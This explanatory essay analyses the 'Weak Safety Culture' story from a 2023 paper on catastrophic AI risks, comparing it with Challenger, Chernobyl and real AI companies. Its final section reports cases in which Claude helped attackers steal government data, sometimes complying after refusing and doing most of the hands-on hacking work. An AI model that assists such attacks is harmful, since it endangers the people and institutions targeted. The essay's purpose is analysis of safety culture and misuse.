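# The "Weak Safety Culture" Story in "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks"

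## The 2023 paper and what its story says

"Weak Safety Culture" is a one-page fictional story about an AI company. The company's executives twice overrule their risk officer, and terrorists then use its technology to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The story appears in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a paper that Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released in June 2023 and last revised that October. The authors wrote for a wide audience, so the paper relies on plain language, pictures and stories, with little technical detail.

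"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" sorts the dangers into four categories. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for example by designing a pathogen. An AI race is competition that pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them. Organizational risks come from human error, poor procedures and the complexity of the systems within the organizations that build AI. Rogue AIs are systems that pursue goals against human interests and that people cannot bring back under control. For each category, the paper describes hazards, tells one or more illustrative stories, suggests remedies and outlines a good outcome. It presents the stories as hypothetical, to help readers picture the risks. "Weak Safety Culture" comes late in the section on organizational risks, which opens with the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters.

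Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats danger in practice, regardless of its written rules. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" says that where safety culture is strong, people see safety as "a key objective rather than a constraint on their work". A Chief Risk Officer (CRO) is a senior executive responsible for identifying and reducing an organization's risks. Misuse safeguards are measures meant to stop people from using an AI model to do harm, such as training it to refuse to help with a cyberattack. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

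### The plot, and where each check fails

The company is deciding whether to train a new model. Its CRO, whom it hired only to comply with regulation, says the previous model showed some worrying hacking ability. The CRO calls the company's safeguards against misuse promising but not robust enough for much more capable models. The CRO also warns, based on limited evaluation, that the next model could make it much easier for malicious people to break into critical systems.

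The other executives are unconcerned. They argue that existing procedures work well enough and that the company is already "going above and beyond" because competitors have done much less. They also expect the safeguards to be better by the time of release, since research on them continues. Outnumbered, the CRO reluctantly signs off.

None of these answers addresses the CRO's warning. The CRO had accepted that the safeguards were promising for current models but doubted they would work for the next one, so their record so far settles little. Competitors' practices affect the company's standing in the industry, but not whether its own model is dangerous. A more serious argument would be that a laxer rival would release the same capability anyway, but nobody in the story makes it. The promise of better safeguards is the most reasonable of the three answers, and it would have had some value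 if the company had agreed not to release the model until they were ready, but nobody proposes this. The CRO's signature was the only formal check at this stage, and the CRO signs without getting any concession in return. In fairness to the executives, the evidence they have is thin, as the CRO admits.

A few months after the release, news breaks that police have arrested a hacker for using the model to try to breach a large bank. The attempt failed, but the hacker, who was relatively inexperienced, got further than anyone had before. The company quickly updates the model so that it no longer gives that kind of help, but makes no fundamental improvements. The check that fails here is learning from incidents, because the company treats the attack as a defect in one feature when it was also evidence about the safeguards as a whole.

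Several months later the executives meet again to discuss an even larger model. The CRO argues that the procedures have clearly been insufficient and that the company needs "more than a band-aid solution". The others reply that the hacker failed and that the company fixed the problem soon afterwards. One adds that some problems cannot be foreseen in enough detail to fix before deployment. The CRO agrees, but asks for a delay so that research can improve the safeguards. The CEO answers, "That's what you said the last time, and it turned out to be fine."

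The CRO warned at the first meeting that the model would make hacking critical systems much easier, and a near-novice then got deeper into a bank than any expert. The CEO counts this forecast as a false alarm because the money stayed in the bank, though the forecast had largely come true. The remark about unforeseeable problems also supports more caution, because a company that cannot predict which weakness an attacker will find has reason to want wider safety margins before release.

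The CRO resigns and keeps quiet, because all employees have had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which bars them from criticizing the company in public. The public therefore knows about the bank hack but not that anyone inside the company had warned of such a thing. A "new, more agreeable" CRO quickly approves the plans. The company trains, tests and deploys its most capable model yet under its existing misuse safeguards. A month later it emerges that terrorists have used the model to break into government systems and steal nuclear and biological secrets. Someone detects the breach, but the information has already spread.

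Both meetings are about whether to train a model. The company tests the final model before deployment, but the story includes no point where a test result could have stopped the release.

### Who never appears

Nobody threatens or punishes the CRO for dissenting, and the other executives listen and reply. The paper lists open discussion without fear of retribution as a mark of a strong safety culture, and the company's meetings seem to meet that standard fairly well. But the CRO has no power and nobody outside the executive team to appeal to. The story has no board of directors, outside auditor or active regulator. Some regulation evidently exists, since the company hired a CRO to satisfy it, but no official inquires into the CRO's work or reasons for leaving. The state appears only as the police who presumably arrest the hacker and as the victim of the final theft.

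The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body of bank supervisors, sets out standards for bank CROs in its *Corporate governance* guidelines (2026). The CRO of a large bank should report directly to the board or its risk committee, and should be able to meet them without executive directors present. Under that rule, the CRO in the story could have appealed to the board or its committee after the executives said no. The board or its committee should also approve any appointment, dismissal or other change to the position, which would have made it harder to quietly appoint an agreeable successor. A bank that removes its CRO should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor, though this rule might not have helped here, since the fictional CRO resigns.

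Under another provision, a bank that lacks adequate risk processes for a new product should delay the product until it has them. The CRO asks for nearly the same thing at the second meeting. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision also observes that CROs who sit on loan-approval committees can face a conflict if they later need to criticize a loan, so some banks give them only a veto. The fictional CRO faces a similar conflict, having signed off on the model whose safeguards the CRO now calls insufficient.

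This model was readily available to Hendrycks and his co-authors. The committee published an earlier version of the principles in July 2015, according to *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023), a summary by the Bank for International Settlements. That version already included an independent CRO with access to the board, internal auditors accountable to the board, and supervisors who require remedial action where a bank's governance falls short. The principles are guidelines, which each country applies as it sees fit, and a bank can follow them on paper while its executives ignore the CRO. Still, they show that the fictional company lacks much of an ordinary bank's structure.

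### What the CEO should have concluded from the bank hack

The CEO's argument has some logic, because if a company releases a model and no disaster follows, that is some evidence that its safeguards work. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates the problem with what the CEO counts as "fine".

Suppose the company's safeguards are either weak or strong, and nobody knows which. If they are weak, a release has a 20% chance of catastrophe, a 30% chance of a near miss and a 50% chance of nothing notable. If they are strong, the chances are 2%, 5% and 93%. Before any release, weak and strong safeguards look equally likely, so the chance of catastrophe is the average of 20% and 2%, or 11%.

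Now the company releases a model and nothing happens. Strong safeguards produce that result more often than weak ones do (0.93 against 0.50), so the chance that the safeguards are weak drops from 50% to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.93), or about 35%. The chance of catastrophe at the next release becomes 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.02, or about 8%, so the company can be a little more confident.

If the release instead ends in a near miss, the chance that the safeguards are weak rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%, because weak safeguards produce near misses six times as often as strong ones (0.30 against 0.05). The chance of catastrophe next time rises to about 17%.

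| What the company knows about the last release | Chance that the safeguards are weak | Chance of catastrophe at the next release |
|---|---|---|
| There has been no release yet | 50% | 11% |
| Nothing happened | 35% | 8% |
| There was no catastrophe, but it does not know whether there was a near miss | 45% | 10% |
| There was a near miss | 86% | 17% |

The CEO reasons as if the company were in the second row, but the bank hack has put it in the last. The absence of a catastrophe would be little reassurance even to someone who didn't know about the hack, since it lowers the estimate only from 11% to 10%.

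The exact percentages don't matter, but the direction of the change depends on the assumption that near misses are more common when safeguards are weak. The executives could argue that good defenses also produce failed attacks. That would be a fair reply if the company's safeguards had stopped the hacker, but in the story the model helped the hacker, and the company had to change it afterwards so that it would stop giving such help. The misuse safeguards therefore do not seem to have saved the bank.

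A second problem is that the calculation so far treats the next release as a repeat of the last, but the executives are discussing a larger and more capable model. If the greater capability doubles the chance of catastrophe under weak safeguards, from 0.20 to 0.40, and does not change it under strong ones, the risk is about 35% after a near miss and about 15% after an uneventful release. The 15% is higher than the 11% the company started with, so a good record with one model can fail to offset the added danger of the next.

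People do make the CEO's mistake. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and only the failed one differently. In further studies, people who knew of a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. The researchers concluded that a near miss lowers the risk people feel, but does not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, the CEO could accept every figure in the table and still feel reassured.

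How people describe a near miss seems to matter a good deal. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that, in choices about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling, people who read a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while people who read it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. At the second meeting, the CEO's position is close to the first reading and the CRO's to the second, though both know the same facts about the bank. None of these experiments involved executives at an AI company, so they make the CEO's reaction believable but don't show how common it would be there. Tinsley has since written that many man-made disasters, perhaps most, follow near misses that organizations could have learned from, and that they often fail to learn partly because of basic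 psychology and partly because of poor leadership.

### An "accidental" risk that ends in a crime

In its conclusion, "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" assigns each category of risk a type of cause: intentional for malicious use, environmental or structural for the AI race, accidental for organizational risks, and internal for rogue AIs. "Accidental" is an odd label for this story, because the model does not malfunction, the executives make their decisions deliberately, and the terrorists intend the theft.

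The paper also includes a story called "Bioterrorism", listed under malicious use, in which a startup's bioengineering model leaks and an extremist group uses it to design and release a lethal virus. In both stories, a company fails to control a dangerous model and a group wants to do harm with it. They differ mainly in emphasis. The extremists take up most of the plot in "Bioterrorism", while "Weak Safety Culture" gives the terrorists one sentence and takes place almost entirely among the company's executives.

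"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" acknowledges such overlaps in a separate discussion of how the risks connect. In its example, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its systems leaks, and someone with malicious intent gets hold of it. Competition thus raises organizational risk, which in turn raises the risk of misuse. "Weak Safety Culture" contains only the second of these links, and in a different form, because the terrorists use a model that the company chose to deploy rather than one that leaked. The events don't start with a race either. Competition comes up only once, when an executive remarks that the company is already doing more than its rivals. The story is best read as an organizational failure that enables deliberate misuse.

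After an accident, repairing the part that broke does a lot of good because the same fault might otherwise recur, but an attacker who finds one route closed looks for another. This is why the company's fix after the bank hack is so inadequate. The company lacked what the paper calls a security mindset, which means looking at a system as an attacker would and considering the worst case as well as the average one.

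In 2025, Hendrycks reprinted the story word for word in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook for advanced undergraduates and postgraduates. In the paper, a list of remedies directly follows the theft of the secrets, but in the textbook a section on rogue AIs comes next, and the section on corporate governance is more than 400 pages later. The book's website still emphasizes accidents. Its page for this part of the book, the AI Safety Book's *Organizational Risks*, has three review questions. Students could not use the story to answer the first, which is about naming two catastrophes that happened without competitive pressure or malicious intent.

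## Challenger and Chernobyl in 1986, and what the paper draws from them

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss Challenger and Chernobyl in the pages before "Weak Safety Culture", not in the story itself, mainly to argue that catastrophes happen even without competitive pressure. By the time the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, they write, "the space race between the US and USSR had largely diminished". The reactor that exploded that April at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, belonged to a state-run project that they describe as free of international competition. The first review question on the textbook's website relies on the same claim.

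Nobody meant to cause either accident. It is less clear that competition played no part, especially in the loss of Challenger.

### The O-rings

Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the company Morton Thiokol built from stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, one as a backup. At ignition, pressure from the burning fuel was supposed to push the rings into the gap and close it. On Challenger, the seals in one joint failed and hot gas escaped. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, found that no other part of the shuttle contributed to the accident.

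Engineers had known about the weakness for years. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol had predicted it would close. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". The shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, came back with a partly burned ring, although nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Rogers Commission found that as the damage recurred, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable.

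In March 1984, for example, they justified the next flight by citing a calculation that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches and a test in which a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. They later cut the predicted maximum to 0.070 inches, but in April 1985 a ring lost 0.171 inches. In response, Marshall formally barred further launches, but its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived the bar for six flights in a row. That December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, though engineers were still looking for a fix. The Thiokol engineer behind the request told the commission he had made it "because I was asked to do it."

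### The night before the launch

The forecast for January 28 was as low as 18°F (−8°C) overnight and about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. Cold stiffens rubber, so the rings would take longer to seal. On a conference call the evening before, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C). That was the temperature of the coldest earlier flight, on which a lot of soot had leaked past the rings.

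George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule at the last minute, after 24 successful flights without one. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one of them told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later, the company recommended launching. Thiokol normally had to prove that it was ready, but Lund later told the Rogers Commission that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready."

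Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who argued hardest against the launch, admitted on the call that he could not quantify his concerns. The story's CRO has a similar problem, because the warning rests on limited evaluation. In Boisjoly's case, useful numbers were already available, but the managers that night compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather. The commission later looked at every flight and found damage on 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above, and on all 4 at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been about 1 in 300. That figure is rough, because the commission drew the dividing line after seeing the data, but it shows that evidence can look weak only because nobody has analyzed it. Nobody in the story proposes a fuller evaluation of the next model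 before the company trains it.

The senior officials responsible for the Challenger launch never heard about the engineers' objection, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. The fictional CEO, by contrast, hears the CRO's warning in person and dismisses it, so better communication inside the company would not have helped.

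### Feynman's Russian roulette

At the story's second meeting, the CEO ends the argument with "I'm sure it will work out, just like last time." The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, found the same reasoning at NASA. He called it "a kind of Russian roulette", in which people lower their standards "because we got away with it last time".

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman wrote that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The 24 successful flights did little to show which estimate was right, because even with a risk of 1 in 100, 24 successes in a row would happen about 79% of the time.

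The damaged rings were better evidence of the risk than the safe landings. Officials had noted that the worst erosion was only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The design has failed even though the bridge is still standing, and nobody can say how far the next crack will go without understanding the first.

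The fictional executives make this mistake about the bank hack when they treat what the hacker still had to do as a safety margin.

### Was NASA competing?

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a culture of "maintaining the pace of launches" overtook safety at NASA, and then that the Challenger mission went ahead "despite the absence of competitive pressure". Both statements can be true only if the pace of launches had nothing to do with competition.

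The Rogers Commission reported that nine flights in 1985 had already strained NASA. The agency had scheduled 15 for 1986 and aimed for 24 a year by 1990. It was so short of spare parts that workers took 45 of about 300 required parts from other shuttles to prepare Challenger. Some contract staff worked 72 hours a week or more. Officials held Challenger's main readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit, so they could not consider the O-ring damage that inspectors later found on that shuttle's boosters. The commission traced much of this pressure to promises NASA had made to customers. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice "in order to accommodate a major customer", namely NASA.

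The House Committee on Science and Technology was blunter in *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), finding that the drive for 24 flights a year "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". The committee said that NASA's attempt to turn itself into a "quasicompetitive business operation" had put productivity ahead of safety. It also blamed Congress and the administration, which had wanted a reliable schedule at "internationally competitive flight costs". Europe's Ariane rocket was by then competing with the shuttle to launch commercial satellites.

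Hendrycks and his co-authors could reasonably reply that the superpower race had eased, that NASA had published the target of 24 flights itself, and that an organization without a close rival can still overreach in pursuit of its own plans. The commission also found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed it to launch that day. But this reply supports a narrower claim than the paper's. It shows that a catastrophe does not require a race, because production pressure (pressure to deliver on schedule and within budget) can also come from customers or an organization's own targets, but not that NASA faced no competition.

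The paper's Sverdlovsk example has a similar weakness. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military research facility in the city and killed at least 66 people. Hendrycks and colleagues say the facility faced no significant competitive pressure, but it was a military laboratory during the Cold War.

The narrower claim also fits the story better, because the executives refuse the CRO's request for a delay without citing a rival or any other reason to hurry.

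### Chernobyl

Chernobyl supports the paper's argument more firmly because the plant had no commercial rival, though the need to produce electricity still affected the timing of the test that led to the accident. The staff wanted to find out whether a turbine slowing down after a power cut could run the cooling pumps until the backup diesel generators started. They had begun reducing the reactor's power on April 25 when the regional grid controller asked them to keep supplying electricity. The request delayed the test by about nine hours, which left the night shift to run it.

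The reactor's power then dropped almost to zero. The operators restored some of it by pulling out most of the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons. This left the reactor in a dangerous state because of two flaws in its design. When its cooling water turned to steam, the reaction sped up, which produced more steam. The control rods also had graphite sections at their lower ends, so inserting them from the fully raised position briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor within seconds.

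Hendrycks and colleagues first attribute the Chernobyl accident to a test that "an inadequately prepared night shift crew" mishandled. A few pages later, they mention design flaws and poor operating procedures in a passage on why staff should question what they are doing. Their first account is closer to the original international findings than to the revised ones.

Both sets of findings came from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). After meeting Soviet experts in Vienna in August 1986, the group produced the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1, which mainly blamed the operators. The group revised this view in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, which gave much more weight to the reactor's design. The operators had been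 accused of breaking a rule against running the reactor at such low power for long, but no such rule existed. Soviet designers had also learned about the control-rod flaw in 1983, from tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, and had not corrected it.

By 1992 the group saw a weak safety culture among the Soviet organizations that designed and regulated reactors, as well as at the plant. This was a large change in emphasis, but the group did not clear the operators, and the IAEA says it stands by its general conclusions of 1986 about the causes.

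Dyatlov (1995), the plant's former deputy chief engineer, argued in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* that INSAG-7 still gave an inaccurate picture of the accident. For example, he disputed the theory that a high flow of cooling water had made the water start to boil at the bottom of the core. Dyatlov had supervised the test and gone to prison over it, so he had a strong interest in how the accident was explained, but he also knew the plant well.

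The later account is more useful for understanding the story, because everything that goes wrong inside the fictional company follows from decisions by executives, not mistakes by junior employees. The Ignalina tests also closely parallel the bank hack. In both cases, people with the power to correct a serious flaw learned of it from an event that did little harm, and they left the flaw in place.

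INSAG introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on Chernobyl and published a fuller definition in 1991. Experts therefore first applied the diagnosis in the story's title to a state industry with no competitors, which is a point in the paper's favor.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave an influential explanation of why NASA kept flying with damaged O-rings. In a 1996 book on the launch decision, she attributed it to the normalization of deviance, in which a departure from safety norms comes to seem acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong. She argued that the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. She contrasted them with "amoral calculators", who knowingly break a safety rule because they think the benefits are worth it. The Rogers Commission took a harsher view. According to *Power to Explore*,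 a history of the Marshall center, it concluded that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's theory to AI companies. It draws on earlier research for four mechanisms that encourage this kind of drift, and illustrates them with Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. It does not use Chernobyl as a case.

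Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, and eventually people who want caution have to prove their case. Past success creates false assurance when people take the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Structural secrecy means that the division of work and the chain of command keep warnings from people who could act on them, even if nobody is hiding anything. Independent oversight erodes when overseers become too close to or too dependent on the people they oversee.

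| Mechanism | Challenger | "Weak Safety Culture" |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year | The executives refuse a delay but mention no deadline |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe return made erosion seem more acceptable | The CEO cites the last release as proof that the next will be fine |
| Structural secrecy | The engineers' objection never reached the officials in charge of the launch | The CEO hears both of the CRO's warnings |
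| Eroded oversight | Safety engineers reported to managers who were under pressure to launch | A more agreeable CRO replaces the one who objected |

Only false assurance closely matches the story. Structural secrecy hardly appears in it, because the non-disparagement agreement is a deliberate restriction that keeps the public uninformed, while the executives know everything they need to know. NASA had a clear case of structural secrecy in February 1985. Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis of the O-rings that warned about cold weather, but only a single chart reached the top-level flight review. The chart did not mention temperature and called the risk acceptable partly because of the backup ring, which NASA had officially stopped counting on as a backup in December 1982.

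Oversight at the fictional company gets weaker when the CRO leaves, but it was weak from the beginning, so there was little to erode.

People can hear a warning and honestly think it mistaken. Thiokol's managers overruled an explicit warning hours before the launch, yet Vaughan concluded that the people who approved the launch believed it was safe. The fictional executives, who also overrule an explicit warning, could therefore still be the sincere believers of Vaughan's theory. They sound sincere enough when they say that their procedures work, and the CEO appears to mean it when predicting that all will be well. The choice of a more agreeable CRO looks more calculating, though it is unclear from the story who made it or why.

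A better reason to doubt that the theory fits is that NASA relaxed an existing standard, while the fictional company never sets a limit on how much hacking ability a model may have. The design allowed for no erosion, but over several years NASA and Thiokol came to accept more and more of it. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable flying within the range of past experience, and objected only when the forecast fell far outside it. The fictional story covers only two releases, and its CRO has doubts from the start. It shows how normalization might begin, but Vaughan described a slower process that drew in the skeptics too.

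### Limits of the comparison

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their argument. They chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases can show how organizations drift but not how often drift ends in disaster. The full evidence also exists only after a disaster. Until then, if safety researchers leave or a company revises its safety policy, that could mean the company is drifting or that it is learning. One way to tell the difference, they suggest, is to check whether policy changes follow new safety findings or competitors' moves.

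They also concede that AI companies think more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and that AI failures are harder to measure. An engineer can remove an O-ring from a booster and see how much of it has burned away, but the CRO has no equivalent measurement to show the other executives.

That difference affects the length of the delay requested in each case. Thiokol's engineers could name a temperature, and in the first call that evening the company suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. The CRO asks for a delay until research has improved the safeguards, which could take months and has no obvious end. The fictional executives would be giving up more than NASA would have, and a fair judgment of them should account for that.

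The story ends with an attack, whereas the loss of Challenger and the explosion at Chernobyl were accidents. The House committee looked for signs of sabotage or terrorism in the Challenger case and found none. Attackers, unlike cold weather, can learn from one another's failures. A shuttle's boosters burn for only about two minutes per flight, while attackers can keep trying for as long as a company offers its model. When the CEO says that last time "turned out to be fine", the last model may still be on sale, and someone may still be looking for a way to misuse it.

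## Warnings, silence and misuse at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

The fictional CRO leaves quietly because every employee has signed a non-disparagement agreement. When Hendrycks and colleagues published the story in June 2023, OpenAI had apparently been pressing departing employees to sign such agreements for years. The public learned of this only in May 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms on May 17, 2024. People who signed could never publicly criticize OpenAI or even mention that the agreement existed, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. People who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

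Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years, resigned in April 2024 and did not sign. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's article. Its CEO, Sam Altman, apologized and said he had not known about the equity provision, though Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it. On May 23 the company told former employees that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and never would. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it was also releasing most of them from the agreements. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, but only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them.

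The story mentions no way for employees to decline the agreement. OpenAI presented its version to employees when they left, and they could refuse if they were willing to risk the money. But OpenAI's terms were harsher than the story's in one way, because they kept the restriction itself hidden. Outsiders who heard no complaints from former employees could easily have assumed that those employees had none.

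Even after refusing to sign, Kokotajlo was only partly free to speak, because he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. The CRO would probably have had the same problem. The public most needed to know what the company's evaluations had found and that its executives had heard two warnings, but a company would normally treat both as confidential. Without the non-disparagement agreement, the CRO could have criticized the company but perhaps not explained why.

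### People who spoke up

Unlike the CRO in the story, several people at real AI companies raised safety concerns publicly. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a complaint that closely matches the story's title.

Barkett and colleagues cite public departures like this one as evidence of structural secrecy, but a researcher may also resign because the leaders heard the warning and disagreed, as in the story.

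On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous ways to report concerns, and support open criticism. It also asked them not to retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks, which would have helped with the problem Kokotajlo still had.

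Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. The only person employed by either company at the time who signed by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who still works there. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial, and it pointed to its anonymous hotline for employees.

The dissent had some effect on contracts. OpenAI promised to drop the clause from its standard exit agreement, and Anthropic removed similar terms from its severance agreements that summer. But the letter dealt with broad dangers, from entrenched inequality to human extinction. It contained no forecast like the CRO's, which covered one model and one kind of misuse and which the public could have checked against later events.

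### Attackers who used AI models

The story's predictions about misuse are easier to check, because Anthropic publishes accounts of attackers it has caught. The main ones are *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and a second *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found another large case when it discovered a hacker's conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems, which The Star describes in *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026).

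| Case | Attacker | Targets and outcome | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, reported August 2025 | A criminal whom Anthropic called sophisticated | Stole data from at least 17 organizations, including government bodies, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000 | Mostly narrow: banned the accounts and built a filter for this kind of activity |
| Ransomware sales, reported August 2025 | A seller who could not make working malware without AI | Sold ransomware to other criminals for $400 to $1,200 | Broader: banned the account and added new ways to detect malware |
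| Espionage, detected September 2025 | A professional group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state | Targeted about 30 organizations and got into a handful | Broader: banned the accounts, improved its hacking filters and began work on earlier detection |
| Mexican government, from December 2025 | A person or small group with no known link to a state | Stole 150 gigabytes of data, including tax and voter records, according to Gambit | Broader: banned the accounts and used examples of misuse to train Claude; a newer model had monitoring that could interrupt misuse |
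| Espionage, reported September 2026 | An operation consistent with Russian state espionage | Targeted more than 20 organizations and took over 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority | Unclear: stopped the activity and said it had strengthened its safeguards |
| Espionage, reported September 2026 | A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organizations and took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency | Narrow: banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity |
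| Political hacking, spring 2026 | One French-speaking activist | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets and took records of party members and donors | Unclear: stopped the activity and said it had strengthened its safeguards |

All of these cases involve Claude, partly because Anthropic describes the misuse it finds in unusual detail, so they are not a fair sample of misuse across the industry. They also leave out attackers nobody has caught.

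The CRO's first warning holds up well. The story's hacker is relatively inexperienced, and so were some of the real ones. The ransomware seller depended on AI for the basic parts of the product. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned over a year and found that technical skill no longer separated high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. How well they coordinated AI systems to carry out an attack mattered more.

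Experienced attackers benefited too. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

In the story, the bank hack fails, so the CEO can say things turned out fine. Many of the real attacks succeeded, so an executive could not describe them all as near misses, but could still point out that none of them was a catastrophe.

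### How firm the evidence is

According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026), independent researchers questioned Anthropic's 2025 espionage report because it included no technical traces that others could check.

The Mexican case left more evidence, but some of the supposed victims did not accept it. Gambit later counted nine breached agencies, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026). Mexico's tax authority had found no sign of a breach in its access logs, the electoral institute had identified none, and the state of Jalisco denied that hackers had entered its systems. Anthropic confirmed that the hacker had misused Claude, which had sometimes refused requests and sometimes complied. OpenAI said its models had refused to help the hacker, but Gambit said the hacker had used them for advice and, in its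 later account, to carry out the breaches.

The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, confirmed that it had been attacked. This is the theft that a government body has most clearly acknowledged, though it is one of the less serious ones. The Commission detected the first signs on October 22, 2026, and said the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool. The attack reportedly disrupted its personnel systems, including payroll, for more than 10 days, according to Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*. Kovacs (2026), in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*, reported that the Commission later found the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of people who used its EU Academy website.

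Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the agency said that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were new, and that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is somewhat reassuring, but the story requires only a badly defended government system and someone with a reason to break into it, not a new kind of attack. The agency sounded more alarmed about a week later, in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

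None of these sources reports anything as grave as the story's ending, in which terrorists steal nuclear and biological secrets. The Russian-linked operation came closest in one respect, because it stole military drone technology as well as government email. But a theft of weapons secrets might stay hidden for a long time, so the lack of a public report is only moderate evidence that none has happened.

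### Were the fixes as narrow as the fictional one?

Going by Anthropic's own account, its responses were generally broader than the fictional company's patch after the bank hack. But one of its biology cases suggests that even a broader response by one company may not be enough.

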